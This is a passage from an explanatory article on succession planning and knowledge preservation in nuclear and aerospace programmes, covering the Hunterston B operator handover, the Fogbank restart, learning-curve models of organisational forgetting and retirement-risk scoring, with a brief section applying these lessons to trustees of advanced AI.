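# Succession Planning and Knowledge Preservation in Critical Industries

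## What a successor needs in order to take over

Succession planning means preparing someone to take over a role before its current holder leaves. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advises nuclear operators worldwide, uses the term for a systematic effort to develop candidates for key technical and leadership posts. Where a technology is dangerous or indispensable, succession planning can also cover a whole organisation, because a power station or weapons plant may outlast several operators. Knowledge preservation means keeping what the current operator knows in a form the next one can use. Much of the experience with both comes from nuclear power and aerospace, and the same questions now arise in proposals to give trustees control of advanced AI.

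If nobody can replace the holder of a role, nobody can remove them, even if the rules allow it. For example, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, can revoke an operator's licence at its discretion, but in practice it needs another operator ready to take over. Under its guidance for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a site that changes operator must have a licence in force at all times, and the licence holder is responsible for meeting all legal requirements there. If ONR revoked a bad operator's licence before a good operator was ready, the reactor would have no licensed operator. ONR could still issue directions about the site, but it regards these as a weaker form of control than licence conditions.

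The successor is the person or organisation that takes over from the incumbent, the current holder. Planners cannot count on the incumbent's help with the handover.

### A reactor changes operator

A successor needs the artefacts (plant, code or materials), the documents that describe them, the people who know how to operate them, the facilities and suppliers that keep them running, and the legal right to use all of these. The transfer of a Scottish nuclear power station in 2026 involved all five.

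Hunterston B, a nuclear power station in North Ayrshire, stopped generating electricity in January 2022 after 46 years. Its operator, the energy company EDF, had agreed in June 2021 to hand it to the British state, and did so on 1 April 2026, according to EDF's *Transfer complete* (2026). The new operator, Nuclear Restoration Services (NRS), is responsible for dismantling the station. NRS is a subsidiary of the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that cleans up Britain's old nuclear sites.

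A successor to a nuclear station's operator needs control of the station and the land under it. ONR's *The Processing of Applications for Relicensing Existing Licensed Nuclear Sites* (2022), the procedure that the regulator's staff follow, requires an applicant for a new licence to prove that it has full access to the site and control over it, so a landlord must not be able to lock it out. Where a lease or a land transfer is still under negotiation, the new rights must begin at the same date and time as the new licence.

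Thousands of files and records went with the buildings, according to a government news story, *Two weeks to go* (2026). A new operator needs such records to support its safety case, the reasoned demonstration that the plant is safe to run. It also needs them to act as design authority, which means knowing why the designers built the plant as they did and approving any change to it. ONR insists that every licensee have a design authority inside its own organisation. Without the drawings and past safety analyses, a successor could establish the plant's safe limits only by working them out again, and it would struggle to get through ONR's assessment in the meantime.

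EDF also transferred 246 staff. When a site passes from one company to another, ONR expects the new company to keep most of the existing staff, at least at first, to preserve their expertise and knowledge of the site. ONR's (2026) report on the first half of the year covers its inspectors' checks on this at Hunterston B before and after the handover. In February they looked at how EDF was managing gaps in competence until the transfer. In February and March they found that EDF and NRS had drawn up a joint development plan for everyone on the site, and that NRS had assessed where its new organisation would be vulnerable. In late June they judged NRS capable of its current work. The inspectors only sampled the arrangements, but their view carries more weight than the two companies' congratulations to each other because ONR had the power to refuse the licence.

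Plant, papers and staff all depend on outside services. More than 20 contracts passed to Nuclear Restoration Services (NRS), but it continued to rely on EDF for one system. *Transitional Services Agreement (TSA) for Hunterston B Site Asset Management System* (2025), a public contract notice from NRS, states that NRS will pay EDF up to £5.2 million, excluding VAT, for continued access to the software it uses to manage the site's assets. NRS awarded the agreement to EDF directly, without a competition, and called the software essential for regulatory compliance and operational continuity. The agreement runs from April 2026 to March 2028, or to March 2030 if NRS takes up both options to extend, so the old operator will remain a supplier to the new one for at least two years after its departure. Such an arrangement depends on good relations between the two organisations, because a hostile incumbent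 could charge whatever it liked or switch the system off.

NRS also needed its own nuclear site licence to run Hunterston B, one of six licences and permits involved in the handover. British law does not let one company transfer a nuclear site licence to another, so the successor must apply for a new one and show, among other things, that it has cover for injury and damage claims after a nuclear accident. NRS applied to ONR about a year ahead and applied in parallel to the Scottish environment regulator for the permit on radioactive substances, according to ONR's *Regulator receives application for dutyholder change at Hunterston B* (2025). On 18 March 2026 the chief nuclear inspector signed both the new licence and the revocation of the old one, which ONR (2026) presented as the start of the site's decommissioning phase.

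No part of this transfer failed, so it cannot show that one missing item would have halted it. ONR's rules are the evidence that a successor needs control of the site, a capable organisation, the safety case and the licence, because they make each one a condition. The evidence that it needs the software is what NRS was willing to pay for it. The circumstances were also favourable. EDF had already removed the fuel from the reactors, the parties had almost five years from the first agreement, and both wanted the transfer to happen. Paul Morton, EDF's decommissioning director, said in *Two weeks to go* that it had "only been possible due to the strong relationship" between the two organisations. The transfer would have been much harder if the station had still been generating power or the operator had wanted to stay.

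### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The files could not replace the 246 people, because much of what an operator knows is never written down. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has documented, such as in an equipment drawing or an operating procedure. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and sometimes cannot. An experienced operator uses tacit knowledge to see at once that a set of readings makes no sense together, and may be unable to explain how.

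The IAEA distinguishes explicit and tacit knowledge from a middle category, implicit knowledge, which nobody has written down but somebody could. One example is the symptoms by which staff recognise a malfunction. People commonly call implicit knowledge tacit too, but the difference affects how long a successor needs to learn it. A good interviewer can draw implicit knowledge out of an expert in a series of conversations. Tacit knowledge passes between people who work side by side, and the IAEA warns that a newcomer may need several years to acquire it. An organisation may also not discover that it has lost such knowledge until it needs it again. This happened to the US nuclear weapons programme, which had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a classified warhead material.

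Industry and government use several tools to keep an organisation replaceable. The risk assessment in the IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017) scores each post by how soon its holder will leave and how hard the holder is to replace. Knowledge transfer passes what departing staff know to their colleagues through mentoring, interviews or a period of overlap. Record-keeping laws require an operator to make and keep certain records, even if it sees no use for them. Escrow places material such as source code with a neutral third party, who releases it to a named beneficiary if an agreed event occurs. In a handover rehearsal, someone other than the incumbent runs or rebuilds the system from what the incumbent has handed over.

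British nuclear regulation includes a partial version of the rehearsal. ONR may want to see a period of "shadow working", in which an applicant follows its own management arrangements as if it were already licensed, for long enough to correct and retest them. ONR expects the most shadow working when a new company is to become a licensee, or when an existing licensee takes over another's site and brings it under its own arrangements. Shadow working tests whether the successor's organisation functions, but it is a weaker test of whether the successor could manage alone, because the incumbent still holds the licence and is responsible for the site throughout.

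### Three occasions for succession

How much these instruments help depends on why the incumbent is leaving. In a gradual retirement, the incumbent leaves willingly and on a date that everyone can foresee. Examples are an engineer at the end of a career and a company that withdraws by agreement, as EDF did. There is plenty of time, and the main danger is that nobody uses it. In an earlier report on nuclear operating organisations, the IAEA described the typical retiree as someone who can answer questions very easily and whose tacit knowledge nobody has ever extracted. The two are probably connected, because colleagues who can always ask have little reason to write anything down.

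After a sudden failure, such as an insolvency or a serious accident, the incumbent can no longer help its successor. Staff look for other work, unpaid suppliers stop delivering, and nobody is responsible for explaining the files. The successor has to rely on whatever was arranged beforehand. British nuclear regulation makes advance provision for funding. ONR consults the government about an applicant's financial standing before it grants a replacement licence, partly because the state pays for decommissioning as a last resort if a licensee fails. Hunterston B and the rest of the current fleet are also covered by the Nuclear Liabilities Fund, a ring-fenced £20.7 billion fund set up in 1996 to pay for decommissioning. A successor can use this money to hire contractors, but not to recover knowledge of how the plant behaves once the people who had it have dispersed.

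Removing an unwilling incumbent is different again, because everything the successor needs still exists, but the incumbent controls it and has reasons to withhold it. Besides openly refusing to cooperate, the incumbent can offer its best engineers more money to stay, hand over records without an index, or claim that it has no capacity to provide transitional services.

One remedy is to secure the incumbent's cooperation in advance, while it still wants the job. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract*, under which a contractor runs the US government's particle physics laboratory near Chicago, includes a standard federal continuity-of-services clause in which the contractor agrees to train its successor. On written notice, the contractor must provide transition services for up to 90 days after the contract expires, with enough experienced staff to keep the work up to standard, and must negotiate a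 handover plan subject to a government contracting officer's approval. It must let as many staff as practicable stay on to help the successor, disclose the necessary personnel records, and allow the successor to interview staff on site. The government reimburses reasonable costs and pays an additional fee, so the contractor does not lose money by cooperating.

The clause would give a government something to enforce, though perhaps not quickly enough. It requires the contractor to use its "best efforts" and to negotiate "in good faith", and a reluctant contractor could spend more than 90 days arguing about what those words mean. Employees move to the successor only if they agree to. Ninety days is also much shorter than the almost five years at Hunterston B, or the years that tacit knowledge can take to pass from one person to another. The US government starts from a strong position because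 it owns the laboratory and need not fight over the artefacts. Without that advantage, someone who expected to remove a hostile incumbent would want copies of the essential documents and code, and some people trained to use them, outside the incumbent's control before the dispute began.

### AI trustees

An AI trustee is a body that controls an advanced AI system for the benefit of others, under a mandate that allows someone to replace it and sets out when and how it loses control. Two existing bodies have some powers of this kind. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can appoint a majority of the company's board. The trustees hold no financial stake in the company. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company and can remove them.

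Both bodies act through directors. A new board can give new instructions, but the models, engineers and computing contracts stay with the company, and the new board depends on the same staff as the old one. Fuller trusteeship, in which a body would hold the AI system itself under a revocable mandate, is so far only a proposal. That trustee would also be an incumbent, and a clause allowing its removal would work only if another organisation could run the system, just as ONR can sensibly revoke an operator's licence only if another operator can take over.

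## Capabilities that nuclear and aerospace programmes had to relearn

The US government stopped making Fogbank in the early 1990s, decided in 2000 that it needed more, and could not make it properly again until 2008. Builders of rockets, submarines and nuclear reactors have had similar trouble after long gaps in production. Poor planning is often partly to blame. Economists disagree about how quickly factories lose production knowledge.

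### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some US nuclear warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the warheads, will not say what the material is or what it is for. NNSA needed it for the W76, a warhead that the Navy carries on submarine-launched Trident missiles. The United States had ended underground nuclear testing in 1992 and was refurbishing its old warheads to last another 20 to 30 years instead of designing new ones. Most public information about the restart of Fogbank production comes from *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the unclassified summary of an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

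In 2000 NNSA had little of what it needed to resume making Fogbank. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and contractors had since dismantled all of it except a small pilot plant once used to make test quantities. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had kept few records of the process, and almost all of them had retired or left. The government had let its own capability go because it saw no further use for it, and no hostile predecessor had withheld anything.

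NNSA counted Fogbank among the highest risks in the W76 programme from the outset. It planned to build a new plant early, practise on the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make. It estimated that its staff would need two years to test and perfect the process before full production, so it scheduled the new plant at Y-12, a weapons complex in Tennessee, to start up in March 2005.

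The plant started about a year late. Its schedule had no allowance for delays, even though nobody had built a new manufacturing plant at Y-12 for 30 years. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff on the equipment and calibrate the instruments. It also disagreed with NNSA about which safety rules applied, and late in the project NNSA decided on stricter ones, which required earthquake-proof equipment. The manager of the W76 programme could not resolve the dispute, because the construction project reported to a different office. By the time the plant opened, one of the two years set aside for relearning the process had passed.

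NNSA could have practised in the pilot plant while it waited for the new one. It ran the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003 but then moved the money to other warheads. In 2004, when it saw that the new plant would be late, it paid for more pilot work and discovered that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality. GAO concluded that NNSA had still done less than it planned and missed chances to learn more.

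NNSA had considered a substitute for Fogbank in 2000 but dropped it, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. Yet in its review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment, NNSA warned against assuming that a factory can make something again just because it has made it before. NNSA's better reasons were that computer models at the time could not show conclusively that a substitute would behave in the same way, and that the Navy strongly preferred a material that had worked in nuclear tests.

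In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished W76 warhead was due, NNSA found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the weapons laboratories and factories, and began work on a substitute after all. NNSA produced the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The Navy had planned to start loading refurbished warheads onto submarines in April 2008 but had to wait until April 2009, and it replaced ageing parts in the old warheads in the meantime.

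The delay cost $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on solving the production problems, $23 million on the substitute, and $24 million on keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby. Part of the standby money maintained the skills of technicians who had nothing to assemble, so that their knowledge would not be lost too. Accounts that put the total at $92 million count the substitute twice. The $69 million was about 2% of the $3.1 billion that NNSA expected the W76 programme to cost, and it excludes the cost of building the new plant.

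### Whether NNSA had lost the recipe

GAO attributed the trouble to lost knowledge and to NNSA's poor management of its recovery. NNSA knew what it was missing and had a sensible plan to recover it, but did not carry out the plan. GAO's best evidence is that the new plant and the first warhead were each one year late. On this view, a successor can recover lost knowledge if it allows enough time, but NNSA wasted the time it had allowed.

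In a list of questions and answers published in August 2009 and reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA insisted that it "did not lose the recipe for Fogbank or forget how to produce it". It had closed a factory and later had to create a new one from scratch, and it argued that any new factory for a complex material has such difficulties. It conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had made the job harder, but said that it had resolved every production problem and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

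Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the W76's nuclear components, gave a third explanation in a 2009 issue of its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. According to the summary in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff worked out the production process from historical records and built a plant that met modern health and safety standards. The Fogbank they made was purer than the original and did not work properly, because the warhead design depended on an impurity left by the old process. Nobody in the original programme had documented the impurity's role, tested for it or controlled it, although the programme's scientists had noted production failures much like the new team's. Once the new team understood the cause, they changed the process so that the right amount of the impurity was present, and monitored it.

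NNSA's denial is true only in the sense that some written instructions had survived and were used to reconstruct the process. In March 2007, it did not have a recipe that yielded the right product. Even Los Alamos, one of NNSA's own laboratories, called its article "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". NNSA also had a reason to play the matter down, because GAO had just used the episode to question whether the agency could be trusted to design and build an entirely new warhead.

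Advocates of new warhead designs had cited Fogbank as proof that the old warheads would become impossible to maintain. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group opposed to new warheads, argues in *Curating the Stockpile*, its commentary on the Los Alamos article, that the restart proved the opposite, since NNSA solved the problem once it gave it enough attention. That is a fair point, but NNSA needed most of a decade even with a large budget and several national laboratories.

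GAO's account and the one from Los Alamos are compatible. The impurity explains why the new Fogbank failed, and the late plant explains why that failure delayed the warhead, since an extra year of trial production might have exposed the problem in time. GAO claimed only that better management "might" have avoided the delay, and nobody can say how long the search for an unknown cause would have taken if it had started a year earlier.

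The impurity is the most important part of this case for a successor. Implicit and tacit knowledge are both things that somebody knows, but nobody on the original team knew what the impurity did. Interviewing every member before they retired, or working beside them for years as an apprentice, would not have revealed it, and even perfect records of what they knew would not have been enough. The old process worked until somebody changed it, which at Y-12 meant making an apparent improvement. A successor nearly always has to change something, because a supplier has closed or the safety rules are stricter.

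Other kinds of preservation might have helped. If someone had measured the original material, even without a specific purpose, the new team could have learned sooner that theirs was different. A pilot plant that had never stopped running could also have helped, because whoever modernised it would have changed one thing at a time and noticed when the product got worse. Keeping the original material is safer still, because it retains properties that nobody has identified. According to GAO, NNSA benefited from this with the B61 bomb. It needed a plastic that it no longer manufactured, spent $11 million trying to develop an alternative, and failed. It finished the job only because the military relaxed a requirement, which allowed it to use the original plastic, and because it was dismantling other B61s that contained some.

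The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) had predicted something like this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers, they argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to making them. They concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and recreating them would be closer to reinvention than to copying. Reinvention is also a good description of what NNSA ended up doing, although it was trying to manufacture one material and the paper was about designing whole weapons.

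### An engine, a submarine and a reactor

Investigators traced the Fogbank failure to a single missing fact, but in most cases the loss of knowledge is spread across a whole workforce and mixed up with other problems.

| Programme | What was missing | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank (US) | The role of an impurity, most of the staff and the plant | 1 year | $69 million over budget |
| F-1 rocket engine (US) | The unrecorded methods of the people who built it | None, as NASA did not restart production | No restart to pay for |
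| Astute submarines (UK) | Recent experience of designing and building submarines | 57 months for the first boat, as forecast in 2009 | £1.35 billion over budget for the first three boats |
| Flamanville 3 reactor (France) | Recent experience of nuclear construction, especially welding | 12 years | An estimate of €3.3 billion at the start and €12.4 billion by 2019 |

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon and last flew in 1973. In 2012 and 2013, young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama took a surviving F-1 apart, scanned the pieces to make computer models, and test-fired its gas generator, the part that drives the fuel pumps. They were studying whether a modern version could power the boosters of a new rocket.

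Much of the documentation for the Saturn V's F-1 engine survived, despite a popular story that NASA lost the rocket's plans, but it did not fully describe the engines that flew. Skilled workers had built each engine largely by hand, using adjustments and tricks, particularly in the welding, that they never wrote down. The engineers at Marshall therefore had to consult the hardware as well as the drawings.

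The engineers who scanned the F-1 rocket engine had one advantage over NNSA, because they had a finished example to copy. A scan records the exact shape of a part, including any change a welder made on the day. It does not record why the welder made the change or whether the engine needs it. An organisation can copy an engine without knowing this, but it cannot act as the design authority because it cannot judge which changes are safe. The F-1 also does not show how much it would cost to recover the missing knowledge, because NASA chose other boosters and nobody had to build the engine in quantity again.

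Engineers did most of the design work for Britain's Vanguard submarines in the 1980s, but the Ministry of Defence did not sign the contract for the first three submarines of the next class, the Astute, until 1997. By then many experienced designers had moved on, and the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness had cut its workforce heavily. *Learning from Experience*, a 2011 study for the ministry by Schank, Lacroix and colleagues at the RAND research institute, concluded that both the ministry and the industry had greatly underestimated the effects of the gap.

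The ministry had made things harder by transferring some of its responsibilities to private industry at the same time. Schank and colleagues found that both parties underestimated the effect of this too. The shipbuilder had to take on unfamiliar work and learn new computer-aided design software just as it was short of people who knew the old work. The programme recovered partly because Electric Boat, an American shipyard that had continued to design and build submarines, lent it experienced staff, whereas NNSA had nobody to ask for such help with Fogbank.

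EDF started building Flamanville 3, a reactor in Normandy, in 2007, after about 16 years without starting one in France. It planned to finish in 2012 but did not connect the reactor to the grid until December 2024. In 2019, at the French government's request, EDF asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to explain what had gone wrong. Folz blamed a general loss of skills in the French nuclear industry, most obvious in the welding. Some of the worst defects were in welds on the pipes that carry steam out of the reactor building. The safety case required these welds to be good enough for engineers to rule out a break.

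But Folz gave several other reasons for the overrun. EDF's first estimates of cost and time were unrealistic, it began construction with much of the detailed design unfinished, and it did not organise project management properly. Even the defective welds were partly a failure of communication, because the firms that made them did not receive the full quality requirements.

A comparison with China gives some idea of how much of the delay at Flamanville 3 came from lost skills. Flamanville 3 took 17 years, while two reactors of the same basic design at Taishan took about nine years each, in a country that had been building reactors continuously. The Taishan reactors were also several years late, so some of the trouble at Flamanville probably came from the design, which was difficult even for experienced builders. The eight-year difference includes the effects of lost skills, EDF's management,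 a different regulator and different labour conditions, and the comparison cannot separate them.

Some of the bad management that might explain these overruns may itself be an effect of skills lost during the gap. The Naval Submarine League, an American association for people in the submarine business, lists management, along with engineering and testing, among the skills that waste away when there is no submarine to design or build. An organisation that has not run a large project for 20 years is likely to be bad at estimating how long one takes. GAO made a similar point about the Fogbank plant, where a lack of recent experience in managing construction increased the risk of delay.

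### How fast a factory forgets

Forgetting is easier to measure in a factory that makes the same product many times and counts the hours of work that go into each one. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft became cheaper to build as a factory built more of them. His figures gave rise to the "20 percent learning curve", on which every doubling of total past output cuts the labour and materials for each aircraft by 20%. For labour, the usual formula is

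L = A × E^(−b)

where L is the hours needed for one aircraft, E is the factory's experience, A is a constant and b sets the speed of learning. For a 20% learning curve, b is about 0.32.

Wright measured experience by adding up everything the factory had ever made, so that an aircraft from 20 years ago counted for as much as one from last month. Economists who study organisational forgetting, the loss of a firm's production experience over time, let old experience fade:

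E(t) = dE(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here E(t) is the experience the factory retains at the start of month t, q(t−1) is the number of aircraft it made in the previous month, and d is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If d is 1, no experience is lost and the formula gives Wright's total. If d is less than 1, the factory needs a certain level of output to maintain its experience.

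The economist Benkard's 2000 paper *Learning and Forgetting* examines forgetting in the production of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, an airliner of which Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984. Lockheed gave him the labour hours spent on each aircraft. Earlier studies had mostly used military aircraft, which factories tend to build at a steady rate, and this makes forgetting hard to detect. The same data might fit a learning rate of 20% with no forgetting, or 25% with a little. Lockheed's output, by contrast, varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year.

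For the first 112 aircraft the hours fell much as Wright would have expected. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. The hours then rose to a second peak at the 181st aircraft, completed in March 1980. Benkard considered several explanations. One was a strike in late 1977, but production was already very slow by then, and the second peak came more than two years later. Another was that Lockheed kept idle workers on the payroll when orders were low, but then the hours per aircraft should have been highest when output was lowest, and they peaked when output had recovered.

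Benkard's preferred explanation was that experience had left with the workforce. Aircraft assembly depends heavily on manual skill, and a manufacturer that lays people off in a slump often cannot get them back when orders return. Union rules made the losses worse. Senior workers had the right to move up into vacancies, and during layoffs they could take the jobs of junior colleagues, so one opening could change the jobs of as many as ten people. Many workers in 1980 were therefore new to their tasks, even if they had already been working at Lockheed. He also found that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to another, which mattered because Lockheed introduced a shorter model in 1978.

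He estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience every month, which makes d about 0.96. A factory with this rate of forgetting that stopped production for a year would keep 0.96^12, or about 61%, of its experience. On a 20% learning curve, the first aircraft after the restart would take about 17% more hours than the last one before the halt, and on a 25% curve about 23% more. After ten years without production, less than 1% of the experience would remain.

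Forgetting at this rate also limits how much experience a factory can accumulate. At constant output, experience stops growing once the monthly loss equals monthly production, which happens at 25 months' worth of output when d is 0.96. A factory that had made the same aircraft at the same rate for 30 years would have hardly more experience than one that had done so for ten. If it cut its output by nine-tenths, its experience would eventually fall by nine-tenths too, even if production never stopped.

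These calculations describe a factory that becomes slower, a milder problem than NNSA's. Lockheed never forgot how to build an L-1011, whereas in March 2007 the staff at Y-12 could not have made good Fogbank even with 17% more hours of work. The figure for a halt is also an extrapolation, because Lockheed never stopped production for a year.

The rate of forgetting is also in dispute. The best-known estimates come from the American yards that mass-produced Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple calculated that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge each month, according to the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, which quotes the researcher César Hidalgo. At that rate, a yard that closed for a year would retain 3% to 14% of its knowledge.

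Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives and arrived at much lower rates of forgetting. The new data allowed him to account for changes in what the yards were building. If a yard moves on to a more complicated ship, the hours per ship go up, and an economist who does not know about the change will mistake the increase for forgetting. Hidalgo puts Thompson's figure at 3% to 6% a month, which would leave 48% to 69% of the knowledge after a year and is close to Benkard's result for Lockheed. But Thompson himself thought the rate "may well be zero".

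Gerald Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s and had seen what happens on an assembly line when production slows. *Is Forgetting a Problem?*, a Minneapolis Fed article on their research, discusses whether costs then rise because people forget or because the slowdown disrupts the work in other ways. A successor restarting a production line would need to know the cause, since more training would help with forgetting but not with parts delayed by a supplier's closure.

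## Retiring workforces and how to rank the knowledge at risk

NNSA lost the ability to make Fogbank after it shut the factory. An organisation that keeps operating can also lose knowledge as experienced staff retire, but it has years to prepare if it knows who is leaving and what they know. Since about 2000, parts of the nuclear industry have assessed this with a scoring method that began at an American power company and that the IAEA now publishes. The method is cheap and quick, but a manager who relies on the score alone can overlook an irreplaceable expert.

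### Forecasts of mass retirement

Many of the people who ran America's nuclear plants in 2000 had built them, so a large part of the workforce was approaching retirement at the same time. *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (Boyles, 2008) reproduces a survey by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. About half the staff in 2003 and 2004 were between 43 and 52, and fewer than 8% were under 33. The institute estimated that 27% of the 57,900 staff might retire within five years and that another 13% would leave for other reasons.

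Other forecasts were more dramatic. Boyles also passed on a prediction that up to 60% of experienced utility workers would retire by 2010. Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues (2009), in *Risk management of knowledge loss in nuclear industry organisations*, wrote that "literally half" of US nuclear workers would be eligible to retire within five years. Christine Whitman, who co-chaired a pro-nuclear campaign group, gave almost the same figure in Breaking Energy's *With new nuclear plants underway workforce shortage looms* (2013). If half the workforce had left by 2014, it is hard to see how another half could have been ready to retire by 2018.

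Some of the confusion comes from assuming that everyone who could retire will. *U.S. Work Force Survey* (Berrigan, 2010) reported the institute's 2009 survey, which estimated that 48% of staff could be lost over five years. Potential retirees made up 38% of the staff, and the rest of the 48% were people the institute expected to leave for other reasons. The institute counted anyone who would be over 53 with at least 25 years' service within the five years as a potential retiree, whether or not they planned to retire.

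The generation in the survey, aged 43 to 52 in 2004, had reached its sixties or early seventies by the mid-2020s. Yet only 17% of US nuclear workers are now older than 55, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited in the American Nuclear Society's *WSJ highlights current workforce challenges; signs are hopeful*. Most of that generation must therefore have left, but over about 20 years instead of five, and the industry found replacements. The U.S. Department of Energy counted 67,900 nuclear workers in 2024, almost the same as in 2023. Its count includes the fuel industry, so it is not comparable with the trade body's. The department still expects "a significant chunk" of these workers to retire over the next decade, according to World Nuclear News' *US nuclear workforce continues to grow, report finds*.

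Forecasters did worse at predicting how many new jobs there would be. A Los Alamos study cited by the IAEA estimated how many people the US nuclear industry would have to hire if the country built enough reactors to keep nuclear power's share of the electricity market. The industry had 56,000 operating staff in 2006 and would have to hire 63,000 people by 2030, 44,000 to replace retirees and 19,000 to fill new posts. The new posts had not appeared by 2025, when direct employment was about 52,900, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Nuclear Workforce*. The centre projects a peak of just over 66,000 by 2031 if the country expands nuclear generation.

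Aerospace had similar warnings. In 2002 a federal commission on the future of the US industry estimated that about a quarter of aerospace workers could retire within five years. GAO gave much the same figure for NASA's scientists and engineers in 2003, and added that those over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by nearly three to one. But NASA still had about 18,000 staff at the start of 2025, nearly as many as when GAO issued the warning.

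### The Tennessee Valley Authority

A plant manager cannot tell from an industry-wide percentage which engineer to worry about. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, was the first large operator to tackle this problem systematically. TVA had cut its workforce from 53,000 in 1980 to about 13,000 and had recruited very few young people while doing so. In 1999 it concluded that 30% of its staff, about 4,000 people, could retire within five years, according to Nextgov's *Knowledge retention helps agencies retain employees' expertise* (2009).

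The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) began by asking its employees when they planned to retire. About 80% answered, according to *Knowledge Retention*, TVA's overview of the programme, and TVA assumed the rest would retire at 56. Managers then rated how critical each post was. TVA combined this rating with one based on retirement date and used the resulting score to decide where to act first.

TVA's nuclear plants did have the large turnover that was forecast. About 35% of the nuclear staff retired in six years, and another 35% would become eligible to retire within the next five, according to *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006). Hiring figures up to 2009 in Kosilov's *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2011) show that the nuclear group lost some 2,300 people and hired 2,100 over about a decade, while its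 size stayed between about 2,700 and 3,100. Kosilov called this a 74% turnover, which matches hires divided by staff in 2009. The share of the original staff who left may have been lower, because some of the new recruits will have left too.

TVA was much worse at predicting when individual employees would leave than at predicting its total losses. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of TVA's Succession Planning* (2006) found that 64% of those who retired in fiscal 2005 left before the date they had given or that TVA had assumed for them. TVA's human resources staff said this was because workers were uneasy about how managers would use the information and poorly understood the retirement schemes. The assumed dates also made early departures likely. TVA employees retired at about 56 on average, so if TVA assumes that everyone will leave at 56, a large share will leave earlier.

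John Deere, Chevron and the World Bank had already adopted many features of TVA's method by the time CNNMoney (2006) described it. Ed Boyles, a TVA manager who had helped develop the method, retired in 2005 and then worked on more than 20 IAEA projects. The IAEA published the method in *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006) and updated it in 2017.

There is less evidence that this approach works than its popularity suggests, and Boyles and colleagues admit that implementation is "often the weak link". In April 2006 TVA had 41 posts scored as needing immediate action, 23 of them in the nuclear group. The Inspector General found that the nuclear group had made uneven progress, and that the departments responsible for the other 18 posts had given headquarters no information about what they were doing to retain the knowledge. Those departments may have done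 work that they did not report, but TVA could not tell, even though it had already won an award for the programme.

TVA's programme manager told Nextgov that the programme had cut the time needed to train new employees without harming safety. The Inspector General's review found that training programmes had shortened from four years to 2.5, but the company's own documents attributed this to stricter entry requirements for recruits. TVA's nuclear group kept running through a very large turnover. Nobody compared it with a similar operator that had not used the method, so the method's scores may have contributed a lot or very little.

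### Finding the gaps in a team

The IAEA's 2017 version has two levels. Managers first look for competences that the whole organisation is short of, and then score individual employees.

Managers begin with a competence map. For each of the organisation's goals, they list the processes that goal depends on, then the competences each process requires, and the posts and people that supply them. The IAEA suggests eight main processes for a nuclear plant, including operation, maintenance and safety, and several dozen competences, such as water chemistry, fire protection and spent fuel management. They also add competences the organisation will need for future projects.

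Next they draw up a matrix that compares the number of people needed for each competence with the number available, now and after expected departures. In the IAEA's example, a five-person unit runs a plant simulator. One person is about to retire and two will move to other jobs within six months.

| Competence | People needed | People available now | Left after the three departures |
|---|---|---|---|
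| Reactor | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Turbine | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Electrical systems | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Licensing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Instrumentation and control | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The reactor row of the IAEA's table shows one person left, but the number should be zero unless somebody replaces the two people with that competence, because one is retiring and the other is among those moving. This mistake is easy to make when people leave for different reasons and on different dates.

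The example also shows how a matrix can overstate a team's capacity. The "available now" column adds up to nine, although the unit employs five people, because one expert counts towards turbines, electrical systems and licensing. That person cannot do all three jobs at once, and their departure would weaken all three. The IAEA advises managers to assume that each person covers one competence, but does not follow this advice in its own example.

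The unit's most serious gap is in instrumentation and control, where it needs three people and has none. Scoring individual employees would not reveal this gap, because nobody currently does that work. Employee scores and competence maps both miss knowledge that nobody realises the organisation needs. Before 2007, for example, nobody at NNSA could have put control of the impurity in Fogbank on a competence map.

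### Scoring a post

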